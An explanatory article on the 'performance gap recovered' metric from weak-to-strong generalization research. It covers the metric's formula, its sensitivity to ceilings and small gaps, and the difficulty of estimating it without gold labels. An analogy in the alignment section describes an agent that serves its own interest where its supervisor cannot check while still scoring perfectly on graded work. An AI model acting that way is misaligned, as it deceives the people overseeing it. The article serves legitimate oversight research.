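# Whether performance gap recovered measures alignment or capability elicitation

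## What is performance gap recovered, and what was it meant to show?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score from AI safety research that measures how much of a strong AI model's ability comes out when it learns a task from a weaker, more error-prone model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023 and presented a revised version of the paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in summer 2024. They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. They expected that problem to become serious later and wanted to run experiments on it before then.

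### Supervising work that nobody can check

AI companies steer their models largely through human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and further training makes highly rated behavior more common. This works well as long as the raters can tell good responses from bad ones.

Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. People could still rate the code, but their ratings would contain mistakes, and it is unclear what a model much smarter than its raters would learn from those ratings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example, and adds that models already generate vast amounts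 of code. The problem is still open. In March 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested techniques for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. They tested the techniques against three realistic difficulties, and none did reliably well on all three.

In 2023 the problem was also hard to study. According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier work either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising the models of the time, whose work people could still judge. They instead used an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman model. People can still check the large model's answers, so researchers can find out what it learned from its weak supervisor. When the large model outperforms that supervisor, they call the effect weak-to-strong generalization.

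### The three training runs

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It picks up grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning, but it does not yet readily follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that fits the model to a particular job. It uses examples with labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. An example might be a science question with a proposed answer, and its label would be "correct" or "incorrect". The gold label is the answer that the dataset treats as right.

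Burns and colleagues turned 22 language datasets into two-way choices of this sort. They also used chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, and a set of human comparisons between chatbot responses. For each task they did three training runs:

1. **Weak supervisor.** The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels. Being small, it learns the task imperfectly. They then give it a fresh batch of examples and record its predictions. These predictions, mistakes included, are the weak labels.
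2. **Strong student.** They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. It sees no gold labels during this training.
3. **Strong ceiling.** They take another copy of the same large model and fine-tune it on gold labels. This run shows roughly what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

The researchers then score all three models on the same test against gold labels. On the two-way tasks, the weak labels are usually "soft", meaning the supervisor gives a probability (say, 80% likely to be correct) instead of a yes or no.

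The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. But the method works with any pair of models where one is clearly stronger, and it needs no human raters, so other groups can repeat it cheaply. The research group EleutherAI, for example, repeated it with two openly available models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion.

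The strong ceiling is the part of the setup that requires the most interpretation. Burns and colleagues write that its performance should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". Their conference version describes it a little more cautiously, as the strong model applying its full capabilities to the task. The ceiling exists only because the experimenters have gold labels, which nobody would have for a task that people cannot evaluate.

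### The formula

PGR combines the three test results into one number:

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the strong student 72% and the strong ceiling 84%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 24 percentage points. The student recovers 12 of those points, so PGR is 12/24, or 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, the student gets 120 more questions right than its supervisor and still gets 280 wrong.

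A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with flawed labels as an identical model did with gold ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor. As EleutherAI points out, a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would score 0. This is slightly odd, because the basic version of the training rewards matching the weak labels. To score well, the student has to give answers that differ from those labels, mainly on the examples that the supervisor got wrong.

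However, a score of 0 doesn't prove imitation, because a student could also get 60% by making different mistakes. The formula uses only three overall results, not which questions each model got right.

PGR can also be below 0 or above 1. If the student in the example got 54%, PGR would be −6/24, or −0.25, and the student would be worse than the model that taught it. If it got 87%, PGR would be 27/24, or about 1.13. The student would then have scored above the ceiling, which would mean that fine-tuning on gold labels had not brought out everything the large model could do.

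In the best-known result from the original experiments, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, a much weaker system from 2019. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks, though results varied a good deal by task.

### Why a student might do better than its teacher

PGR need not be above 0, because a student trained on a teacher's answers might simply learn to give the same answers.

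Pretraining is the reason to expect a strong model to outperform its weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model should already have good internal representations of the tasks that matter. If a model can write complicated code, they reason, it should also be able to tell whether that code follows the user's instructions. The weak supervisor then doesn't have to teach a new ability, only to "elicit what the strong model already knows". On this view, the weak labels are accurate enough to show the model which task to do, and the model does it using what it already knows.

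*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum post that shares the paper's title, compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader can still learn roughly the spelling and grammar that a clean copy would have taught, because the typos follow no rule the reader would think to consider. The comparison also suggests that the effect should fail when the errors follow a pattern the reader could pick up, since the reader might then learn the errors too.

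The 2023 paper presents this as an intuition, which has since gained some theoretical support. In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) proved that a strong model can outperform its weak supervision when training elicits knowledge the model already has.

### Elicitation, intent and alignment

The argument over PGR depends on keeping three terms distinct. Capability elicitation means getting a model to use an ability or knowledge it already has. The supervisor's intent is what the supervisor is trying to get the model to do, which can differ from the labels it gives, since those may be wrong. Alignment, from here on, means that a model pursues what its supervisor intends, including where the supervisor cannot check.

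Elicitation can succeed while alignment fails. Suppose a bakery owner who knows little about tax hires an experienced accountant. To show him what she needs, she gives him some old returns that she filled in herself, errors included. He sees what the returns are for, ignores her errors and files correct ones, so her flawed examples have drawn out his full skill. But he also advises her on where to put the bakery's savings, which she has no way of judging, and he picks the funds that pay him the largest commission. He knows what she wants and is able to do it, but he isn't trying to. He would still get a perfect mark from anyone who graded only his tax returns.

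This use of "alignment" is close to Paul Christiano's. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property "intent alignment" in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety. For Christiano, alignment concerns an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant can also be aligned without knowing what his employer wants. If he buys her apples because he believes she likes them, he is aligned even if she prefers oranges.

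Burns and colleagues use "alignment" more loosely, describing its goal in terms of behavior: "to steer already-capable models to do what we want them to do". If a model already has the ability and only needs steering, then eliciting the right behavior is most of alignment, and a score for elicitation seems like a reasonable score for alignment. If alignment is about what the model is trying to do, the same score doesn't settle whether the model is aligned. At least some of the disagreement over PGR is probably due to people using different definitions.

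### Capabilities in the subtitle, alignment in the purpose

The paper's full title is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Eliciting Strong Capabilities With Weak Supervision*. The subtitle refers to capabilities, but the opening pages and conclusion are about aligning superhuman models. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), moves from capabilities to alignment within two sentences. It first explains that strong models only need someone to "elicit their latent knowledge", then identifies the critical question as whether the strong model will generalize according to the supervisor's "underlying intent".

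Burns and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that they wanted the student to "learn the intent of the supervisor" without imitating its mistakes. Their 2024 version leaves that phrase out of the matching passage and cuts "for the purposes of alignment" from the sentence about the supervisor not needing to teach new capabilities. The later wording fits more closely with what the experiments measure, but the cuts may not have been made for that reason, since conference papers have page limits and the stated purpose did not change.

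The small supervisor model has no intent in the ordinary sense, so the experimenters treat it as if it were trying to teach the task that the gold labels define. They then count how often the student's answers match those labels. The same number therefore measures both how correctly the student does the task and how well it follows the supervisor's intent.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues present elicitation as only one part of a longer plan for alignment. They want to align the first model that can do alignment research by itself, using weak-to-strong training as one of several techniques, and then have that model help align smarter ones. The abilities they hope to elicit bear directly on safety, and include judging whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true and whether a piece of code hides a security hole. Researchers could build these judgments into a reward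 model, which scores another AI's responses during training, or consult the judgments directly.

The plan assumes, among other things, that a pretrained model will be highly intelligent but have no long-term goals of its own, and so will not deceive its trainers. In the bakery example, this means assuming that the accountant has no interest in commissions. The plan also assumes that a concept such as honesty comes naturally enough to the model for training to draw it out. The team did not think these assumptions necessarily held by default, and called for work to test them or make them true.

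Researchers still use the language of both alignment and elicitation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used PGR to measure success on a problem that they say mirrors "a key alignment challenge", and described the methods they tested as ways "to elicit strong models".

*Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, the forum post with the textbook comparison, discusses whether this work is about alignment or capabilities. It argues that the work matters for alignment because accurate labels for human values are scarce, but that solving the problem would not necessarily solve alignment. Critics of PGR go further, arguing that a high score shows only that training drew out an ability the strong model already had. Defenders reply that getting a model to do a task properly when its supervisor can't is a large part of what alignment will require.

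## How do the ceiling model and the size of the gap affect the score?

PGR divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gain that gold labels would have brought, so the score can change while the student stays the same. In the earlier example, the supervisor got 60% of the test right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, for a PGR of 0.5. If the researchers had trained the ceiling model badly and it had got only 78%, the same student would have recovered 12 of 18 points, for a PGR of 0.67. With a better ceiling model at 90%, PGR would be 12/30, or 0.4.

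### The ceiling is one training run

Ideally the ceiling would be the best performance the strong model can reach. In practice it is the model's performance after a single fine-tuning run, which depends on how many gold labels the researchers have and which training settings they chose. The training method alone can make a large difference. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average accuracy of 82% when they fine-tuned the strong model on gold labels, but only 72% when they froze the model and used gold labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Because the training method affects the ceiling, when they gave a student an extra round of unsupervised training, they gave it to the ceiling model too.

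Some students outperform their ceilings. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues trained large models on a smaller model's solutions to math problems, keeping only the answers that the smaller model gave consistently. Each large model then answered the discarded questions, and the researchers retrained it on both sets of answers. On MATH, a benchmark of hard problems, the weak supervisor got 23.8%, the ceiling 33.2% and the best student 35.2%, for a PGR of 1.21. The student beat the ceiling by only ten questions on this 500-question test, so luck may explain some of the difference. But if the difference is real, every PGR calculated from this ceiling is too high.

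There is still a case for a modest ceiling. Shi and colleagues trained their ceiling model on the same questions as the basic student, with gold answers in place of weak ones, so the difference between the two models comes from the answers. A ceiling trained with every available label would be closer to "everything the strong model knows", but PGR would then reflect both the lower quality of the student's labels and their smaller number.

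*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) shows how much the choice of ceiling can matter when reward models are trained on one kind of preference data and tested on another. Students trained with a method called ANCHOR scored 5.45 points below a ceiling trained on gold labels from the new kind of data, but only 0.23 points below one trained on gold labels from the old kind. The 5.22-point difference comes from the change in data, and a student trained on gold labels from the old kind would also have fallen short by that amount.

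### A better student with a lower score

Burns and colleagues also ran an image-classification experiment in which the more accurate student had the lower PGR. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two versions of DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. The lack of labels ruled out pretraining leakage, the possibility that a strong model's pretraining data included the test task.

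The task came from ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. AlexNet labeled 40,000 photos. The researchers froze each DINO model and trained two linear probes on its activations, the student with AlexNet's labels and the ceiling with gold labels. They then tested the probes on 10,000 other photos.

| DINO version | Weak supervisor | Strong student | Strong ceiling | Student's gain | Gap | PGR |
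|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 7.1 points | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 18.3 points | 41.5% |

The ViT student is the better image classifier. It gets about 350 more photos right than the ResNet student and even beats the ResNet ceiling, which was trained on gold labels. Its PGR is lower because the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is much larger for ViT.

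The ViT student's lower score does reflect a real difference, though. AlexNet's errors lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points compared with training on gold labels, but lowered the ResNet student's by only 3, so the ResNet student reached more of its own potential. But a reader who sees only 57.8% for ResNet and 41.5% for ViT could easily conclude, wrongly, that the ResNet student was more accurate.

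These ceilings could also have been higher. Forty thousand photos is about 40 per category, while the full ImageNet training set has more than a million photos. If more gold labels had raised the ResNet ceiling to 70%, the same student's PGR would have been 31% instead of 57.8%.

When the supervisor, ceiling and test stay fixed, PGR is accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks training methods in the same order. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) defines PGR but reports test accuracy instead, because accuracy gives more detail. PGR is more useful for comparing different tasks or model sizes, but then the ceilings differ. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, for example, PGR fell as the students got larger. With the weakest supervisors, the students' accuracy was roughly flat while the ceiling kept rising.

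### Small gaps make the score unstable

If the weak supervisor gets 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling 90%, PGR is 0.5. A one-point error in the student's measured accuracy would change PGR to 0 or 1. Errors of that size are common because the standard error of an 89% score on a test of 1,000 questions is about one point. If the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling were 24 points, the same error would change PGR by only 0.04.

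The supervisor's and ceiling's scores contain errors too. If the three errors are independent and the gap is large compared with them, the standard error of PGR is approximately:

error in PGR ≈ (1 / gap) × √[ s² + (1 − PGR)² × w² + PGR² × c² ]

Here s, w and c are the standard errors of the student, the weak supervisor and the ceiling. If all three are one point and PGR is 0.5, the error in PGR is about 0.05 for a gap of 24 points and about 0.6 for a gap of 2 points. The second figure is only rough, because a 2-point gap is barely larger than its own error.

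The formula probably overstates the error from the choice of questions, since all three models are tested on the same ones. If the questions happen to be easy and raise every score by two points, PGR doesn't change. But using the same questions doesn't cancel random variation between training runs.

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a measure of training luck, because it reports results for students trained three times each from different random starting points. On science questions, where the gap was 21.3 points, one student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points and its PGR had one of 0.04. On a task that involved picking out details such as restaurant names from spoken requests, where the gap was 8.3 points, a student with the same standard deviation in accuracy had a PGR standard deviation of 0.10. Another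 student on that task had a standard deviation of 5.9 points in accuracy, and its PGR was −0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.72. That result is compatible with nearly complete recovery and with a student much worse than its supervisor. These figures leave out training luck in the ceiling, for which the paper gives a single score.

Small gaps also make improvements look dramatic. Shi and colleagues report that their method raised PGR from 7% to 121% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, a real improvement that looks much larger in PGR because the gap was only 5.6 points.

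### The same students on 500 and 5,000 questions

Shi and colleagues worried about this themselves. Their MATH results came from a 500-question subset of the benchmark's test, on which a single question is worth 0.2 points of accuracy. They therefore retested 13 students from the DeepSeek family of models on 5,000 questions. Here are the results for two of the students:

| | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
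|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4% | 9.34% |
| Strong ceiling | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| Student A | 21.2% (PGR 119.5%) | 19.96% (PGR 98.5%) |
| Student B | 19.6% (PGR 100%) | 17.58% (PGR 76.4%) |

PGR fell for 12 of the 13 students, and the number of students above 100% dropped from seven to three. Student B went from matching its ceiling to recovering about three quarters of the gap.

Shi and colleagues consider the two tests consistent and attribute the lower PGRs to the weak supervisor's lower score. But for student A, nearly all of the drop comes from its own lower accuracy and the higher ceiling, and the supervisor's lower score raises PGR very slightly. For a student level with its ceiling, the error formula gives a standard error of about 0.31 on 500 questions and 0.07 on 5,000, so a drop of 0.2 is unsurprising.

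One reason almost all the students' PGRs fell together in the retest is that the students share a ceiling. If the ceiling model scored low by chance on the small test, every student's PGR was too high. Selection may also have contributed, because the first-stage students in the retest were the three best of seven on the small test, and students picked for high scores tend to do worse the next time.

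### When the supervisor beats the ceiling

PGR assumes that the ceiling model, which is the strong model trained on gold labels, will beat the weak supervisor. Guo and Yang found cases where it didn't in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024). They used Mistral 7B to supervise Llama 3 8B, a newer and slightly larger model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the supervisor got 89.4% and the ceiling model 89.1%. On a test of everyday ethical judgments, the supervisor got 89.4% and the ceiling model 86.5%. Guo and Yang call PGR invalid in these cases and leave it out.

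They were right to, because when the gap is negative, worse students get higher scores. Their basic HellaSwag student got 86.6%, 2.8 points below its supervisor. Dividing −2.8 by the gap of −0.3 would give a PGR of about +9. A better student, trained only on the labels its supervisor gave most consistently, got 90.0% and beat both the supervisor and the ceiling, but its PGR would be −2.

The formula can also give strange results when the gap is positive but tiny. With the same pair of models on GSM8K, the supervisor scored 11.6%, the ceiling 12.6% and the basic student 9.2%, for a PGR of −2.43. Guo and Yang's best method raised the student's score to 12.4% and its PGR to 0.85. The two students' scores differ by about 42 of the test's 1,319 questions. Researchers sometimes drop datasets on which all their models are nearly perfect, but the gap can also be tiny on a hard test like this one.

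### Accuracy, ROC AUC or excess risk

PGR needs some measure of performance to put into the formula, and different measures can give different scores for the same three models.

On a yes-or-no task, accuracy depends on the model's cutoff between yes and no, while ROC AUC does not. ROC AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a supervisor marks too many answers as correct, and the student copies this bias but still ranks answers as well as the ceiling model does. The student's PGR is then 1 by ROC AUC and below 1 by accuracy. ROC AUC is the fairer measure if someone will later adjust the student's cutoff, but choosing a good cutoff usually requires some gold labels or a good estimate of how many answers are correct. If the student has to use its own cutoff, accuracy is closer to what matters.

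Tasks with numerical answers need a different measure of performance. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates PGR from excess risk, which is the average squared difference between a model's prediction and the true value, leaving out random noise in the labels. One of its tasks is guessing people's ages from photos. Suppose that on every photo the supervisor is wrong by 10 years, the student by 6 and the ceiling by 2. Measured in years, the student has recovered 4 out of 8, so PGR is 0.5. The squared errors are 100, 36 and 4, so PGR calculated from them is 64/96, or 0.67. The second score is higher because squaring gives more credit for reducing large errors.

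*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) measures the student's gain as the drop in error from supervisor to student, without using a ceiling. Its main theorem is that when the strong model can represent the task exactly, the gain is at least as large as the misfit, meaning the student's error measured against the weak labels. The drop in error is harder to compare between tasks, but it doesn't become extremely large when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's performance.

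### Averaging over tasks and supervisors

Most experiments produce many PGRs, and a single bad one can dominate the mean. Guo and Yang tried four pairs of models on GSM8K. With basic training, the PGRs were 0.24, 0.01, 0.19 and −2.43. Three of the four students did slightly better than their supervisors, but the mean PGR is −0.50, which suggests that students usually did much worse. The median is 0.10. Dividing the total gain by the total gap, so that tiny gaps count for little, gives −0.04.

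Burns and colleagues used medians for their 22 language tasks, which limits the effect of outliers. But a method could fail completely on a third of the tasks without changing the median, and those failures may matter most for safety.

A PGR averaged over several supervisors can be positive even when the student scored below some of them. Cui and colleagues trained some students on labels from several weak supervisors at once, calculated PGR against each supervisor separately, and took the mean. One student with five supervisors scored 0.671 on the spoken-request task and got a mean PGR of 0.04, but two of its supervisors had scored higher, at 0.676 and 0.680. Its PGR against the best supervisor alone would have been negative.

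### The outperforming ratio

Dong and colleagues also compare the student with a more practical alternative than the ceiling. In their setup, researchers have a small set of gold labels and a large pool of unlabeled examples. They can train a weak model on the gold labels, have it label the pool, and train the strong model on the results. Or they can skip the weak model and train the strong one directly on the small gold set. The outperforming ratio (OPR) compares the two:

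OPR = error of the strong model trained on the small gold set / error of the weakly supervised student

"Error" here means excess risk. If OPR is above 1, the weakly supervised student is better than the strong model trained directly on the gold labels. If it is below 1, direct training would have been the better choice, and it also takes less computing.

A student can have a decent PGR and still lose this comparison. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, the weak model uses 200 independent features of the data and the strong model uses 100, and the two models share some of them. Noise in the gold labels causes errors in the weak model. The student inherits the errors that come through shared features, but with enough weak labels it can average out the rest.

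Suppose there are 400 gold labels, 90 shared features and an unlimited pool of unlabeled examples, and that both models can represent the task perfectly. According to the formulas that Dong and colleagues derive, the errors, as multiples of the noise in the labels, are:

- **Weak supervisor:** 1.01
- **Weakly supervised student:** 0.45
- **Strong model trained on the 400 gold labels:** 0.33
- **Strong ceiling:** close to 0

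OPR is about 0.74, which means that skipping the weak supervisor would have worked better, even though a PGR of about 0.55 looks like a success. If the models shared only 10 features, the student's error would fall to 0.05, PGR would rise to 0.95 and OPR to about 6.7.

The simulations are consistent with this. With 90 shared features, the student beat its supervisor but not the strong model trained directly on gold labels. With 10, it beat both of them when it had enough weak labels and the gold set was of moderate size. As the gold set grew, the directly trained model eventually overtook the student.

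OPR therefore shows whether the weak supervisor was worth using, which PGR can't show because its formula doesn't include the directly trained model. But OPR can't replace PGR, because if the strong model learns almost nothing from a handful of gold labels, a poor student can have an OPR well above 1 and still be far from the ceiling.

The comparison is also harder to apply to people supervising a superhuman model, because their judgment doesn't come from a small set of gold labels that could be used to train the model directly. The nearest equivalent is probably a set of questions that experts can answer confidently, and those are likely to be easier than the questions people need the model to answer.

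## How can the score be computed when nobody knows the right answers?

Nobody can compute PGR without gold labels, and the tasks that motivate the research have none. Some researchers have therefore looked for other quantities that predict how well a student will do. Others argue that PGR only has to work in the laboratory, where it helps researchers find good training methods to use later on tasks they can't score.

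### Where gold labels enter an experiment

Weak-to-strong experiments use gold labels in at least five places:

| Use | In the experiments | When people supervise a superhuman model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weak supervisor | A small model learns the task from gold labels | Not needed, because people bring their own judgment |
| Training the strong ceiling | A copy of the strong model learns from gold labels | Missing |
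| Scoring | Researchers mark all three models' test answers against gold labels | Missing |
| Choosing methods and settings | Researchers keep what gets the best test results | Missing for the task itself, available for tasks people can check |
| Balancing the data | Researchers drop examples until about half of the proposed answers are correct | Missing |

Some methods depend on balancing. EleutherAI tested a version of the confidence loss, an added training term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. The team set the cutoff for counting a prediction as "correct" or "incorrect" at the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. That makes sense only if about half of the answers are correct. On a task that nobody can check, the share of correct answers is unknown, so the right cutoff would be a guess.

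Burns and colleagues concede that gold labels would be missing in the situation they care about. They looked at gold-label results while developing their methods, so the methods risked working only on those tests. To limit this risk, they held out about half of the language tasks and GPT-4, their largest model, during development. They tuned the settings only on smaller models and on 8 of the 22 language datasets.

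On GPT-4 with the weakest supervisor, the confidence loss then raised median PGR across the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. This is decent evidence that a method developed on some models and tasks can work on others. But the held-out tasks also had gold labels, and without them nobody would have known that the method had worked.

### What gold labels are worth when deciding when to stop

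A student that is much stronger than its supervisor often learns the task before it learns the supervisor's errors. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, such students' accuracy often peaked well before they had gone through the training data once. Training should ideally stop at that peak, but finding it requires gold labels.

On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point according to gold labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. It was also about 10 points better than stopping according to the weak labels, at the point where the student best matches its supervisor on held-out examples, so stopping by weak labels achieved only about a third of the available gain. On the reward modeling task, where the model predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer, stopping by gold labels gained about 5 points over training to the end.

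These figures may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favors those that came out well by chance. But they cover only one decision. Researchers also use gold labels to choose learning rates, training methods and much else, so the labels' total value is probably larger.

Better training can make up for some of the missing information. When the gap between the models was large, using gold labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised the student's score by about 15 points with basic training, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss.

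A fixed rule such as "always stop early" wouldn't be enough. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes experiments with a small neural network in which the effect of further training depended on the amount of data. With 75 weakly labeled examples, the student stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000, it eventually overtook the supervisor, so stopping early would have been a mistake. With 20,000, it did well early on and then got worse.

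### Predicting results from the models' internals

Burns and colleagues listed estimating a student's error without labels as an open question. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to at least predict which supervisors would produce better students. They measured the overlap between what the weak model can't learn and what the strong model can learn.

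In their theory, a large overlap is bad, even though it leaves the student room to improve. If the weak model can't express part of the right answer, its labels omit that part, and a student that can express it will learn to omit it too. Errors that the student can't express well mostly disappear.

In one of their examples, the right answer is a number. The strong model's internal representation contains this number exactly, while the weak model's contains it mixed with noise. The weak supervisor's average squared error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from shrinking every answer toward zero and 0.24 from the noise. The student copies the shrinking but not the noise, so its error is 0.16. Since the ceiling's error is close to 0, PGR calculated from squared errors is about 0.24/0.4, or 0.6.

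For the general case, let P_w be a matrix that takes a list of answers and keeps roughly the part that the weak model can express using the main components of its representation. Let P_s do the same for the strong model, let y be the gold labels for n examples, and let I be the matrix that changes nothing. Then:

average squared difference between student and ceiling ≈ ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖² / n

The term (I − P_w)y is the part of the gold labels y that the weak model misses, and multiplying it by P_s keeps the portion that the student inherits. This formula still depends on the gold labels. Xue and colleagues remove them by assuming the worst case, the largest value the expression could take for any labels of the same overall size. This leaves the norm of P_s(I − P_w), which can be computed from the two models and unlabeled examples alone.

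They tried it in three setups:

| Tasks | Strong model | Weak supervisors | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three datasets of molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | A new output layer |
| Two datasets of moral judgments | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 other embedding models | A new output layer |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | The whole model |

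In each setup, they trained a copy of the same strong model on each supervisor's labels and compared the predicted order of the students with their actual test errors. They report a strong rank correlation in all three setups. Among the smaller supervisors for Qwen-7B, the supervisor's size predicted the student's error poorly, but their measure still tracked it closely.

This is useful for picking a supervisor, but it is far from a label-free PGR because it predicts the order of the students' errors, not how much of the gap each one recovers. The experiments keep the strong model and the dataset fixed, so they don't show that it can compare training methods or identify suitable tasks. It also has two adjustable settings, and tuning them for the best predictions would require gold labels. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues used activations from throughout the network because those from the last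 layer gave worse results, so gold labels had already influenced that choice.

The biggest obstacle is that P_w comes from the supervisor's internal activations. If the supervisor is a person, there are none to use.

### The same data with different right answers

There is also a limit on what any label-free method can do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two imaginary worlds that look identical to anyone without gold labels. The inputs are the same, and so are the predictions of the supervisors and of the students trained on them. Only the right answers differ. For one of the supervisors, their definitions give these average squared errors:

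| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 |
| PGR | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The student is worse than its supervisor in world A and better in world B. Even with more unlabeled data, any procedure for telling whether the student is better than its supervisor will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

This doesn't contradict Xue and colleagues' correlations. All their supervisors were trained on gold labels by a known procedure, which makes some possible sets of right answers much more plausible than others. Li and Cai show that knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained narrows down the possible right answers, though usually not to one. Nobody has an equivalent description of how a human expert arrives at a judgment.

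Other label-free scores also depend on assumptions about how answers relate to the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes scoring models by how well their answers help predict one another's. With this score as the reward, a model with 0.135 billion parameters helped train one with 8 billion, reversing most of the loss of truthfulness that earlier malicious training had caused. This is encouraging for supervision by weak models, but the score rewards honest and informative answers and doesn't estimate the distance to a ceiling.

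A few gold labels can provide information that no amount of unlabeled data can. Li and Cai prove that when researchers use n gold labels to choose how much weight to give each of m supervisors, the expected extra error from choosing imperfectly is at most (m − 1)v/n, where v is an upper limit on the average squared size of the labels. With five supervisors and 100 labels, that is 4% of v, however large the student is. The proof covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, and the experiments use synthetic data. *AgentSSL* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build machine-learning programs, has a similar result on real data. On tasks with eye scans and driving scenes, label-free measures were generally very poor at picking the best program, and methods that used 25 labels or fewer did much better.

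The labels have to cover all the relevant kinds of questions, though. If 1% of questions are of a certain kind, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The problem would be worse for a superhuman model, because the questions that people can't label are likely to be the hardest ones, and a sample drawn only from questions people can label would never include them.

### PGR as a laboratory instrument

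PGR could have a role like that of the sensors in a crash-test dummy, which carmakers use to test a car but don't need once it is sold. The forum post *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* describes weak-to-strong generalization as a model of the problem of supervising superhuman AI, meant to help people develop methods. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody can calculate PGR once a method is in use.

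Ansh, in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, describes a possible test in which researchers pick a field where people can check the answers, hide the gold labels, try to get the best performance they can without them, and then use the hidden labels to compare methods. The field can be hard. Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, and that people may be further along in it mainly because they have put in more work. Researchers could also run these tests on the same AI they intend to use, so they wouldn't have to extrapolate from smaller models.

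This defense requires the ranking of methods to carry over from the laboratory to the real task, but not the scores themselves. A method with a PGR of 0.8 in the laboratory might recover only 0.4 of the gap on the real task and still be the right choice, provided the alternatives do worse. Even if the ranking carries over, people would know only which method to use, not whether it was good enough to rely on.

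The original experiments give reasons to doubt that rankings carry over widely. Burns and colleagues found a different best method in each of their three settings:

- **Language tasks:** the confidence loss.
- **Chess:** bootstrapping, in which a chain of increasingly large models each learn from the previous one's labels.
- **Reward modeling:** extra unsupervised training on chatbot conversations.

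Bootstrapping helped in chess but brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modeling, so choosing it for reward modeling because of its chess results would have gained nothing. The ranking of methods varied even among language tasks. In EleutherAI's replication, the confidence loss beat basic training on 16 of 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence that it helps on a typical one. The team concluded that people supervising superhuman models would need a "validation set" with labels more reliable than ordinary human judgment. Such a set is hard to provide, especially when the gold labels are themselves opinions.

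The best evidence for the defense comes from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*. They used gold labels on one dataset to train a small network to predict, from a weak supervisor's internal activations, whether each of its labels was correct. They then used the network on other datasets, without gold labels, to select the weak labels most likely to be right.

This worked well when the format stayed the same. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions also worked on five others. One student, OLMo2-13B, averaged 80.9% on those five with filtered weak labels, compared with 74.7% with unfiltered weak labels and 81.2% with gold labels. Filters trained on easier math problems also worked on harder ones. But filters got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

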